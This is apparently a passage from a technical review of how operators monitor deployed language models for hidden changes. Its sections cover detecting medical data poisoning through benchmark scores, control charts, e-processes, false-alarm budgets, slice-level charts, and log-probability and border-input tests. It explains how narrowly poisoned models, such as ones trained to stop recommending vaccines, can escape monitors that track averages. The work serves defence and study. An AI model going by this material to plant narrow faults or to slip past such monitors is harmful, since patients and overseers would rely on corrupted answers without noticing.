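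Han, Nebelung and colleagues (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024) inserted false medical facts by editing a model's weights directly, and perplexity stayed unchanged. But perplexity is an average, like a score on a broad benchmark, so it can stay the same while some abilities get worse.

### Traces in the medical benchmarks

Yang and colleagues provide the best data for checking whether poisoning leaves other abilities intact. For each of their three tasks, they fine-tuned one GPT-4o model on clean answers and another on poisoned answers, then tested both on MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (questions from medical entrance exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). They concluded that performance on tasks outside the attack "appears unaffected or minimally affected".

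Their scores are:

| Fine-tuning task and data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, clean | 81.93% | 73.58% | 64.30% |
| Vaccine, poisoned | 78.87% | 69.88% | 62.30% |
| Drugs, clean | 80.83% | 73.06% | 67.70% |
| Drugs, poisoned | 80.20% | 71.72% | 61.20% |
| Diagnostic tests, clean | 80.20% | 72.36% | 61.60% |
| Diagnostic tests, poisoned | 81.46% | 72.70% | 64.30% |

Yang and colleagues also report a standard error for each score, which makes it possible to test the differences. On MedMCQA, the model with the poisoned vaccine data scored 3.70 points below its clean counterpart. The standard errors are 0.68 and 0.72, so the difference has a standard error of √(0.68² + 0.72²), or 0.99. Dividing 3.70 by 0.99 gives *z* = 3.7. Here are the same calculations for all nine pairs:

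| Poisoned task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | −3.1 (*z* = −1.9) | −3.7 (*z* = −3.7) | −2.0 (*z* = −0.9) |
| Drugs | −0.6 (*z* = −0.4) | −1.3 (*z* = −1.4) | −6.5 (*z* = −3.1) |
| Diagnostic tests | +1.3 (*z* = +0.8) | +0.3 (*z* = +0.4) | +2.7 (*z* = +1.3) |

Two of the nine differences are too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, even after correction for the higher chance of a false positive across nine comparisons. The usual correction multiplies each *p*-value by nine, which gives about 0.002 for the vaccine model on MedMCQA and 0.02 for the drug model on PubMedQA.

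A paired test would be more sensitive, because it counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The published scores don't include the number of such questions. If the clean and poisoned vaccine models differed in correctness on 10% of the roughly 4,200 questions in MedMCQA, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.99 to about 0.49 points, and *z* would rise to about 7.6.

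These results don't show that smaller shares of poisoned data would affect benchmark scores similarly. Yang and colleagues trained the poisoned models in this comparison entirely on poisoned answers, whereas only 1% of the examples in *PoisonForge* were poisoned. In the published peer reviews, which carry the study's earlier title, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, one reviewer called the use of 100% poisoned samples "quite extreme". The researchers replied that they had also tested smaller shares, and that complex medical tasks could require a high share for the full effect. Smaller shares changed the targeted recommendations less in those tests, but the researchers report no benchmark scores for models trained on a mix of poisoned and clean data.

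### Variation between ordinary updates

The standard errors in these calculations account only for the random selection of test questions. Fine-tuning also adds random variation, because two clean training sets, or even two runs on the same data, can produce models with different abilities. To decide whether a drop is suspicious, an operator needs to know how much scores vary between legitimate updates.

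The three clean models give a rough idea of how much scores vary without poisoning. They scored 61.6%, 64.3% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, a range of 6.1 points. The difference between the highest and lowest has *z* = 2.9, almost as large as the 3.1 for drug poisoning on the same test. The drug-poisoned model scored 61.2%, only 0.4 points below the lowest clean model. Its apparent loss of 6.5 points is large mainly because its clean counterpart happened to have the highest score of the six models.

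The MedMCQA result is harder to explain this way. The clean models scored between 72.4% and 73.6%, and the poisoned vaccine model scored 69.9%, well below all of them. A comparison with the average of the clean models makes the contrast clearer:

| | Vaccine poisoning, MedMCQA | Drug poisoning, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three clean models | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Score of the poisoned model | 69.9% | 61.2% |
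| Distance below the average | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Standard deviation of the clean scores | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Distance in standard deviations | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The two poisoned models are about equally far below the clean average. That distance is within the normal variation among clean updates on PubMedQA but unusual on MedMCQA. Damage is therefore easier to detect on a benchmark where clean updates score similarly than on one where their scores vary widely.

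Even the MedMCQA result is uncertain, because three clean models are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If scores after clean updates follow a normal distribution, a *t*-test that accounts for the small sample gives *p* ≈ 0.05, which is not significant after correcting for nine comparisons. The three clean models were also fine-tuned on different tasks, so the differences between them combine the effect of the task with random variation between runs. Poisoning probably lowered general medical performance in this case, but there is too little data to establish that.

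More test questions or a paired test would measure the difference between two models more precisely, but neither would show whether poisoning or an ordinary update caused it. Suppose exactly one of the highest- and lowest-scoring clean models on PubMedQA answered correctly on 15% of the questions. A paired test would then raise *z* for the gap between their scores from 2.9 to about 5, making a harmless difference look even more significant.

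A live accuracy chart has the same limitation. Suppose the clinics' graded questions resembled MedMCQA and an update replaced the clean vaccine model with the poisoned one. With one false alarm per million graded answers, the best chart would detect the 3.7-point drop after about 2,100 answers, or five days of the nurses' grading. If the questions instead resembled PubMedQA and a harmless update replaced the clean drug model with the clean diagnostic-test model, the chart would alarm sooner, after about 970 answers.

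Tests aimed at the changed topic can provide a much stronger signal than an average, but their results also depend on the model chosen for comparison. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-2 70B recommended the COVID-19 vaccine to 8.0% of the patients in Yang and colleagues' test. Clean fine-tuning raised that rate to 86.6%, while poisoned fine-tuning lowered it to 2.5%. An operator who compared each new model only with the original would see a change of 79 points after the clean update and 5.5 points after the poisoned one. The two fine-tuned models differ from each other by 84 points.

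An operator can measure how much scores normally change between updates by running the same tests after each one and recording the differences. The developer can add to this record by repeating an update with a different random seed or by retraining without a new data source. If poison came from that source, retraining without it also produces a clean model for comparison, which operators usually lack.

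A longer record of clean models lets an operator detect much smaller changes. Suppose an operator checks nine scores after an update and accepts a 5% chance that at least one raises a false alarm. With three clean models for reference, a score would have to be about 15 standard deviations from their average to count as unusual, but with ten, about 3.8 would be enough. These thresholds assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution and that none of the reference models is poisoned.

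## False alarms and scarce labels in tests of monitors

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that alarms every day will detect every change. Two 2026 studies measured both rates and got nearly opposite results.

### Two tests with opposite results

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored four safety classifiers, models that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as rephrased harmful requests. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Leong also ran the monitor on control streams with no change, and counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the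 paired control stream raised no alarm.

By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. It raised an alarm in all 800 changed streams, so the 106 failures were all due to false alarms. In 68 runs the first alarm came before the change, and in 45 the monitor raised an alarm on the control stream (seven runs had both). The false-alarm rate on control streams was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

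Those rates look low because each control stream had only 500 prompts and the monitor ignored alarms during the first 200 or 400. Across all the control streams, it raised 45 false alarms on the roughly 160,000 prompts where it could have alarmed, or about one every 3,600 prompts. At that setting, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would get more than 20 false alarms a day.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect a decline in reasoning. Language models were given 48 math problems whose details arrived over several turns of conversation. When the conversation included the model's own earlier replies, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 90% to 69%. Şenol arranged the completed sessions into streams that switched from one condition to the other, then ran several detectors on measures of answer quality, with the overall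 chance of a false alarm held at 5%. The best configuration detected the switch in 6.7% of streams, barely more often than it would have raised an alarm with no switch.

One reason for the difference is the size of the change. Leong replaced all of the harmless traffic with mostly harmful prompts, which moves a safety classifier's scores a long way. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of prompts changed. A CUSUM chart could detect a change in 4% of prompts, but only after about 930 prompts. Leong also points out that the main benchmark measures changes in scores, not declines in accuracy.

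Small drops in accuracy are also harder to detect in short streams. Şenol simulated 100-turn conversations in which accuracy started at 80%, again with a 5% false-alarm target. For an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns, accuracy in a single conversation had to drop by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

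But length doesn't fully explain the 6.7%. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 69% has a *D* of about 0.16 per session, so a well-tuned accuracy chart should detect it after about 30 graded sessions, and 48 were available. The choice of signal probably mattered more. Two of the measures, coherence (whether consecutive reasoning steps avoid contradiction) and stability (how similar repeated answers are), tended to rise after the switch. In a second experiment, with real 100-turn conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has adopted a wrong running total can reason from it consistently, so a chart that signals when stability falls will not detect the error.

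The second experiment also lacked a period of normal operation. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns even when the questions stayed equally hard, so the data meant to define normal behavior already included the decline.

### A false-alarm budget

An operator with plenty of labels can start from how many false alarms the team can handle. Suppose a large medical assistant produces 100,000 labelled answers a day and is normally wrong on 5% of them. Investigating an alarm takes several people a few days, so the team accepts one false alarm a quarter, and γ is therefore 9 million answers. The operator wants to know the smallest lasting rise in the error rate that the best chart would detect, on average, within a week (700,000 answers).

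Dividing one small-shift formula by the other removes *D* and leaves an equation for the threshold *h*:

$$\frac{\text{detection delay}}{\gamma} = \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{e^{h} - h - 1}$$

The left side is 0.7/9, or 0.078, which gives *h* = 3.67. The delay formula then gives *D* = 0.0000039, which corresponds to a rise of 0.061 percentage points. The last column of this table shows how large a slice must be for a complete failure (an error rate of 95%) to cause such a rise.

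| False alarms | γ (answers) | Threshold *h* | Smallest rise found within a week | Slice that fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3 million | 2.15 | 0.041 points | 0.046% of traffic |
| One a quarter | 9 million | 3.67 | 0.061 points | 0.067% of traffic |
| One a year | 36.5 million | 5.48 | 0.078 points | 0.087% of traffic |

When set to give one false alarm a quarter, the chart could detect a total failure on a topic that gets 67 questions a day, after about 420 extra wrong answers. Allowing twelve times as many false alarms only about halves the smallest detectable rise in the error rate. The number of labels matters more. With 400 labels a day, as in the smaller group of clinics, and still one false alarm a quarter, the smallest rise detectable within a week is about one percentage point.

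### Why real false-alarm rates are higher

The budget assumes that errors are independent. Suppose patients ask five questions per conversation, and errors in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the error count then doubles, because 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. If the operator keeps the quarterly threshold, false alarms will come about every 18 days instead of every 90.

The budget also assumes that the operator knows the normal error rate exactly. Estimating it from a month of data, or 3 million labels, gives a standard error of 0.013 points, about a fifth of the 0.061-point rise that the chart is meant to detect. If the estimate is one standard error too low, false alarms will come about every 41 days. Leong found the same effect in a simulation of a different test. Over 500 prompts, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true normal mean, but up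 to 4.5% when it used an estimate from 500 scores. With 2,000 scores, the maximum fell to 2.2%.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) recommends changing the alarm limits over time to keep the chance of a false alarm the same at each step. The operator finds these limits by simulation, which can account for a changing mix of cases. Simulated limits can also allow for uncertainty in the baseline, as in a chart described later in this section.

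Thresholds set by experiment have their own uncertainty. Leong set each threshold from only 50 unchanged streams. Şenol calculates that if a monitor raises no alarm in 12 unchanged streams, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

Harmless variety in traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and computer code, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but hardly changed in another run of the same planned experiment, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

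Many operators repeat an ordinary significance test as new data arrives instead of using a control chart. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 independent daily tests is 51%. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, simulated a model with constant quality and found that a repeated *t*-test raised a false alarm in about 80% of runs. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a rolling *z*-test on scores from a language-model judge after every new observation, and it raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. CUSUM doesn't have this problem, because its false-alarm interval already accounts for checking after every case.

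### Late and selective labels

Labels often arrive late. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay that depends on neither the model nor the right answer only makes the accuracy estimate lag. If every label takes a month, every alarm comes a month later. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor with instant labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never raised one during the simulation.

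An operator can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence before labels arrive, but only while that confidence is well calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, calibration gets worse and these estimates typically overstate performance.

A language-model judge can also provide quick labels, but it may change when its provider updates it. To distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the monitored product, Li kept a fixed set of human-graded answers and had the current judge regrade them regularly. A change in the product cannot affect those old answers, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. The method identified an update to a newer judge model in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter grading prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120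 runs.

Selective labels can bias the accuracy estimate however long the operator waits. Suppose the clinics learn of errors only from complaints. If the assistant never tells a patient about the shingles vaccine, the patient has no reason to complain, so the omission will not appear in the data.

A model's advice can also change the outcomes that operators use to judge it. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to return within a month, and 60 of them would return without extra care. A follow-up appointment halves a patient's risk of returning. If doctors schedule appointments for half of the flagged patients, 45 return. If doctors grow to trust the model and schedule appointments for all 100, 30 return. The model's apparent precision falls from 45% to 30%, although its predictions of what would happen without extra care are as accurate as before.

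Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, studied monitors that avoid this effect by using only patients who received standard care. When doctors trust the model, however, few high-risk patients remain in the data. In the simulations, the model's errors grew most among patients with high predicted risk, and more trust generally slowed detection. A chart that gave extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients, to make up for the missing ones, had no power when trust was high.

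Their own chart compares outcomes with predictions among patients with similar predicted risk, which removes the bias if doctors' decisions depend only on factors the chart accounts for. Its alarm limits allow for uncertainty in the estimated baseline. On real surgical records, with a baseline of 200 patients, the chart began monitoring a model of postoperative nausea in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so the alarm alone could not identify the cause.

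Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared criteria and data sources for monitoring a model of hospital readmission. The criteria were average predictive value (how often the model's positive and negative predictions are right), predictive value within subgroups, and whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any subgroup. The data came either from doctors' ordinary decisions or from patients assigned to follow-up partly at random. In theory, each monitor had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points.

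A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment gave erratic results across the 12 simulated settings. It was fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because doctors' use of the model had already lowered the model's apparent precision, but in other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that adjusted for treatment, those that looked for overly extreme predictions were consistently the most powerful, especially when the decline was small or affected few patients. But their alarms are harder to interpret, and an alarm can mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

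Randomly assigning follow-up sped up detection when the change affected outcomes after follow-up, because doctors scheduled follow-up for fewer patients when the choice was theirs. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without follow-up. An operator therefore can't assume that experimental data will give faster alarms than ordinary records.

### Changes too small to matter

With enough labels, a chart will detect changes that nobody would act on. Heinrichs gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 94.99%. Retraining or replacing a model is expensive, so Heinrichs argues that an alarm should require a relevant deviation, meaning one larger than a tolerance Δ that the operator chooses in advance. If μ₀ is the baseline and μ(t) is the model's quality at time *t*, the test looks for evidence that:

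$$|\mu(t) - \mu_0| > \Delta$$

The test smooths the recent quality measurements and allows for dependence between them. It raises an alarm when the smoothed value differs from the baseline by more than a tolerance Δ plus a margin for chance variation. An ordinary test is the special case Δ = 0. The alarm also covers improvements, since an unexplained gain in accuracy may deserve investigation.

The argument has some practical support. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test found a highly significant difference, but none of the differences mattered in operation.

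For narrow harm, however, a tolerance on the average has the same drawback as wide limits on a fixed chart, because it can be larger than the entire effect of a serious fault. At 100,000 questions a day, a tolerance of one percentage point allows about 1,000 extra wrong answers a day, all of which could be on one topic. More labels would only make the operator more certain that the average was within tolerance.

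A smaller tolerance doesn't solve this, because the size of a change in the average is a poor measure of how serious it is. To catch a complete failure on a 0.1% slice, Δ would have to be below 0.09 points, but then the harmless flu-season rise of 0.16 points would also count as relevant.

The method can use any measure of quality, so the operator can instead set a tolerance on the rate of a rare, serious error, such as an omitted vaccine. A tolerance of 0.02 percentage points would allow trivial variation, but a complete failure on the 0.1% slice would still exceed it. The operator has to decide in advance which errors are serious, and the graders have to record them separately.

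### Tests that stay valid at every look

Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the operator checks. Most use an e-process. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses one to stop AI agents that are likely to fail at a task.

An e-process is like a gambler's wealth in a series of bets that something has changed. The wealth starts at 1, and after each case the operator multiplies it by a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio has this property. In the earlier example of an error rate that rises from 10% to 20%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 2 and a right answer by 8/9. At the normal error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

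The wealth therefore has no tendency to grow on average until the error rate rises. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, states that the chance of its ever reaching 1/α is then at most α:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

For a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), detection takes about ln(1/α)/*D* cases, where α is the false-alarm probability. With α = 1% and *D* = 0.05, that is about 92 cases.

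That figure assumes the change is present from the start. The logarithm of the wealth is the same running total that CUSUM uses, but without the floor at zero. After 10,000 normal answers in the example, this total has fallen to about −370 on average, and the assistant would have to give more than 8,000 answers at the higher error rate before the test raised an alarm. CUSUM's floor prevents this delay, but it also means that a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Methods called e-detectors combine bets that start at different times, so they detect late changes faster, but they control the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of ever raising one.

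The guarantee requires the next multiplier to average no more than 1 while the model is unchanged, whatever has happened so far. The cases don't have to be independent. Li's test of the judge meets this condition because each regraded answer is a random draw from a fixed set. Live traffic often violates it. For example, if one patient's misunderstanding makes the next answer more likely to be wrong, a bet on another error becomes favorable even though the model hasn't changed.

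Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used an anytime-valid test to monitor forecasts of electricity use, weather and other series. On artificial data that met the test's assumptions, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. On real data with no added errors, all 135 runs did, although the test's false-alarm guarantee would allow only about seven. E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135.

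The real series may have contained genuine changes, so some of those alarms could have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the full forecasting system on artificial data without drift, and it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The system's scores therefore violated the test's assumptions, though the experiment didn't identify which part of the system was responsible. The system also responded to each alarm automatically, and during one disturbance in the weather data this response made the forecast error 12 times larger. Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor on data with no change before relying on its stated false-alarm rate.

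An e-process also needs a known baseline, or enough data to estimate one. When Sadhuka and colleagues don't know the usual distribution of scores, they set the threshold from past successful runs. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, their method needs at least 59 such runs.

Anytime-valid monitors, which control false alarms however often the results are checked, can still miss a narrow change because averaging dilutes it. In Li's experiments, a mild decline confined to one topic never set off an e-process that pooled all topics, even when the stronger judge graded 30% of the answers. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, found that an anytime-valid monitor detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space.

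## Monitors that test parts of behavior separately

A complete failure on one slice barely changes the overall error rate, but it raises the slice's own error rate from 5% to 95%. An operator who charts that slice separately needs only a few graded answers to detect the fault. The difficulty is choosing the right slice and getting enough labels for it.

### A chart for one slice

Suppose a CUSUM chart follows only the medical assistant's answers about shingles, and the error rate on them jumps from 5% to 95%. A wrong answer is then 19 times as probable after the change as before it, so it adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the sum. A right answer subtracts the same amount. The average evidence per case is:

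$$D = 0.95 \times 2.94 - 0.05 \times 2.94 \approx 2.65$$

A threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, keeps false alarms at least a million shingles answers apart on average. Dividing 13.8 by 2.65 gives 5.2, so about five shingles answers are enough to detect the change. Five wrong answers in a row set off the alarm, and each right answer that comes between wrong ones delays it by two answers.

If shingles questions are 0.1% of traffic, the operator has to grade about 5,500 answers on all topics to get enough about shingles, compared with 184,000 for a chart of the overall error rate. The clinics that grade 400 answers a day would need two weeks instead of 15 months.

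### The cost of watching many slices

The operator doesn't know in advance that shingles is the topic to watch. Suppose the clinics chart 1,000 slices, and each chart receives as many cases as the single one did. Together, the charts raise false alarms 1,000 times as often. To restore the original rate, the operator makes each chart's false-alarm interval 1,000 times as long, which adds ln(1,000) = 6.9 to the threshold. At 2.65 per case, the alarm then takes about three more shingles answers, or eight wrong answers in a row instead of five. A million slices would add only about five cases to the original five.

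The correction isn't necessary if the slices don't overlap, because each graded answer then moves only one chart. If each of a thousand charts raises one false alarm per million of its own answers, together they raise one per million graded answers, the same rate as a single overall chart. The correction matters when slices overlap, for example when the same answer counts toward a topic, a clinic and an age group.

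Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a common threshold of this kind caps the expected number of false reports at a chosen rate multiplied by the expected monitoring time, even when the streams of data depend on one another. They also show why an operator can't promise that, say, at most 5% of reported slices will be false. If nothing has changed but the charts will eventually raise an alarm anyway, an operator who waits for the first alarm gets an entirely false report, however long it takes.

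Their other procedure lowers the threshold when several streams look suspicious together. If ten slices have strong evidence at once, the threshold for each drops by ln(10) ≈ 2.3. For a complete failure, this reduces the number of cases needed per slice by less than one, but the reduction is larger when each case carries little evidence.

### When the effect within a slice is small

Suppose the error rate on shingles questions rises only from 5% to 7%. *D* is then about 0.0038, and a chart of that slice with γ = 1,000,000 takes about 1,900 shingles answers to detect the change. Watching 1,000 slices with the full correction requires another 6.9 units of evidence. That adds about 1,800 answers here, nearly doubling the delay, compared with three cases for a complete failure.

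The main obstacle is then collecting enough graded shingles answers. If shingles questions are 0.1% of the graded answers, the clinics would need 13 years to grade 1,900 shingles answers. The slice chart would still provide more evidence of this fault than the overall chart, but neither would be useful in practice.

If the same rise affects every topic, the overall chart detects it with far fewer graded answers, only 1,900 in total. By then, each of 1,000 equal slices has contributed about two answers, too few for any single slice chart to raise an alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that methods that pool moderate evidence from many streams can raise an alarm sooner than methods that must also identify which streams changed. An operator therefore has reason to keep the overall chart alongside the slice charts, since each detects changes that the other is slow to find.

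### Choosing slices and finding labels

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, lists slice-level detection among the standard techniques for finding failures that aggregate results hide. But someone has to define the slices. A clinic can sort questions by topic, language or patient age, but it may never think to create a slice for patients over 50 who take a particular drug and ask about vaccines.

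Monitoring a slice that is slightly too broad still helps. Suppose the nearest chart covers all vaccine questions, which are 1% of traffic, and a tenth of those questions concern shingles. When the shingles answers fail, the error rate on vaccine questions rises from 5% to 14%. The chart detects this rise in fewer than 240 vaccine answers, or 24,000 graded answers overall. This is several times slower than with a chart for shingles alone, but much faster than with the overall chart.

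Software can also search for the affected group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for any subgroup with an unacceptably large loss of performance, then tests which changes in the data explain it. In experiments on real data, the method found subgroups that people could interpret and suggested corrections that reduced the loss. Dolin and colleagues still list identifying affected subgroups as an open problem for monitors that test the joint distribution of inputs and correctness. They suggest setting a minimum subgroup size based on clinical considerations. This keeps the search from flagging a few patients the model got wrong by chance, but it also keeps the search from finding changes that affect only groups below the minimum size.

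Even a chart of the right slice needs labels. If shingles questions are 0.1% of traffic, the clinics receive 40 of them a day, but a daily random sample of 400 answers would include only one every two or three days. If the nurses graded all 40, they could detect a complete failure within hours. That would take a tenth of their grading time, so they could do it for ten such topics but not for 1,000. The extra grading makes the most sense for rare topics where an error could cause serious harm.

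### Comparing two versions on one behavior

An operator can avoid waiting for labels by comparing a model's current outputs with its earlier ones. This tests whether the model's behavior has changed rather than whether its answers are right.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model. A scoring program rates each answer for one behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from past scores how the two versions differ and bets on the next pair of scores. The test is anytime-valid, so the operator can check the result after every batch without invalidating it. Because the test compares whole distributions of scores, it can detect a change even if the average stays the same.

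The researchers removed the safety training from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving ten versions of each along the way. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least changed versions in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. False positives stayed below 5%. When the researchers compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, the test found a difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

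Operators can also set a tolerance, which Richter and colleagues suggest basing on a harmless change. For toxicity, they used the shift in scores when the same model ran with different sampling settings. With that tolerance, the test still flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. One of these had become more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. These alarms were correct, because fine-tuning had changed the behavior, but operators should expect such a test to often flag updates made for ordinary reasons.

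The test detects only changes in the behavior that the operator chose to score, and only if the prompts elicit that behavior. Richter and colleagues state that they did not design the test for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. A change in 0.1% of answers barely alters a distribution of scores, just as it barely alters an average.

### Tracking log probabilities

A fault that affects only a few answers may still be detectable elsewhere in the model. Training usually adjusts most of a model's parameters, so even training on one topic slightly changes the probabilities of words on unrelated topics. Most of these changes are too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy monitoring misses them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, describes a test that measures the probabilities directly.

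The operator sends the model a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is the same, because other users' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The operator therefore repeats the request, averages the log probability of each token, and does the same at a later date. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

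$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens observed, and the two terms are the average log probabilities of token *i* in each period. To test whether *S* is larger than chance would explain, the operator repeatedly splits all the responses into two random groups and recalculates *S*. If random splits rarely produce a value as large as the original *S*, the model has probably changed.

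To test the method, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 slightly altered models. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The fine-tuned variants were trained for 1 to 512 steps, each on one real conversation.

They compared three tests by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means it separates changed from unchanged models perfectly.

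| Test | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Sampled text from 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

(The costs are at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.)

The confidence intervals for the log-probability and algebra tests overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage is cost. The algebra test did well partly because it compares the two models' accuracy on each question and averages the absolute differences. A gain on one question therefore can't cancel a loss on another, as it can when comparing average accuracy.

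The log-probability test was the most sensitive to very small changes. It reliably detected a model that had lost about 0.1% of its weights. The algebra test needed a loss of about 6%, and the sampled-text test needed a loss of half.

All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. This weakness in the tests matters for targeted poisoning because *PoisonForge* planted its behaviors far more successfully with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But TinyChange used the same very low learning rate for both methods, and developers commonly choose a much higher one for LoRA. Real LoRA updates may therefore be easier to detect than TinyChange's LoRA variants.

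None of the 290 variants contains a backdoor or a deliberately planted behavior. The benchmark shows that the test can detect tiny weight changes, so the test would plausibly detect most poisoned updates, but the benchmark doesn't measure this directly.

An operator can also learn little from AUC about false alarms in continuous use. Testing every hour means 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about 88 false alarms. The researchers used a much stricter rule for their survey of live endpoints. They compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses and flagged a change only if *S* was at least 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Because that average moves, a series of small changes could go undetected unless the operator also keeps a fixed reference.

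Many operators can't use the method because their endpoints don't return the log probabilities it requires. When the researchers tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 23% of those that responded returned log probabilities.

### Border inputs

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, from largely the same group, needs only a model's output text. It uses what the researchers call border inputs, which are prompts where the model's top next tokens are nearly tied.

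Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature close to zero, the model always picks the most probable one. For most prompts, one token is clearly the most probable, so a tiny change in the probabilities doesn't affect the output. If two tokens are tied for most probable, as they are for a border input, the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change can break the tie so that only one appears. The researchers prove that as the temperature falls to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero for an ordinary prompt, but grows without limit for a border input under almost any small change to the weights.

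Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and fluctuations in the calculation make them fairly common in practice. To find them, the operator sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one output as border inputs. In the recommended setup, the operator then records 50 responses to each of five border inputs and later checks each input with three new responses.

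On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this setup reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only outputs reached 0.61 at the same price. When the change was only a single step of full fine-tuning, the border-input test still had an AUC of 0.87.

With only three responses per prompt, the test can produce false alarms by chance. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4. This happens on all five border inputs at once in about one of every 1,024 tests, or eight or nine times a year with hourly testing. The researchers avoided this problem on live endpoints by reporting only changes that lasted at least four days.

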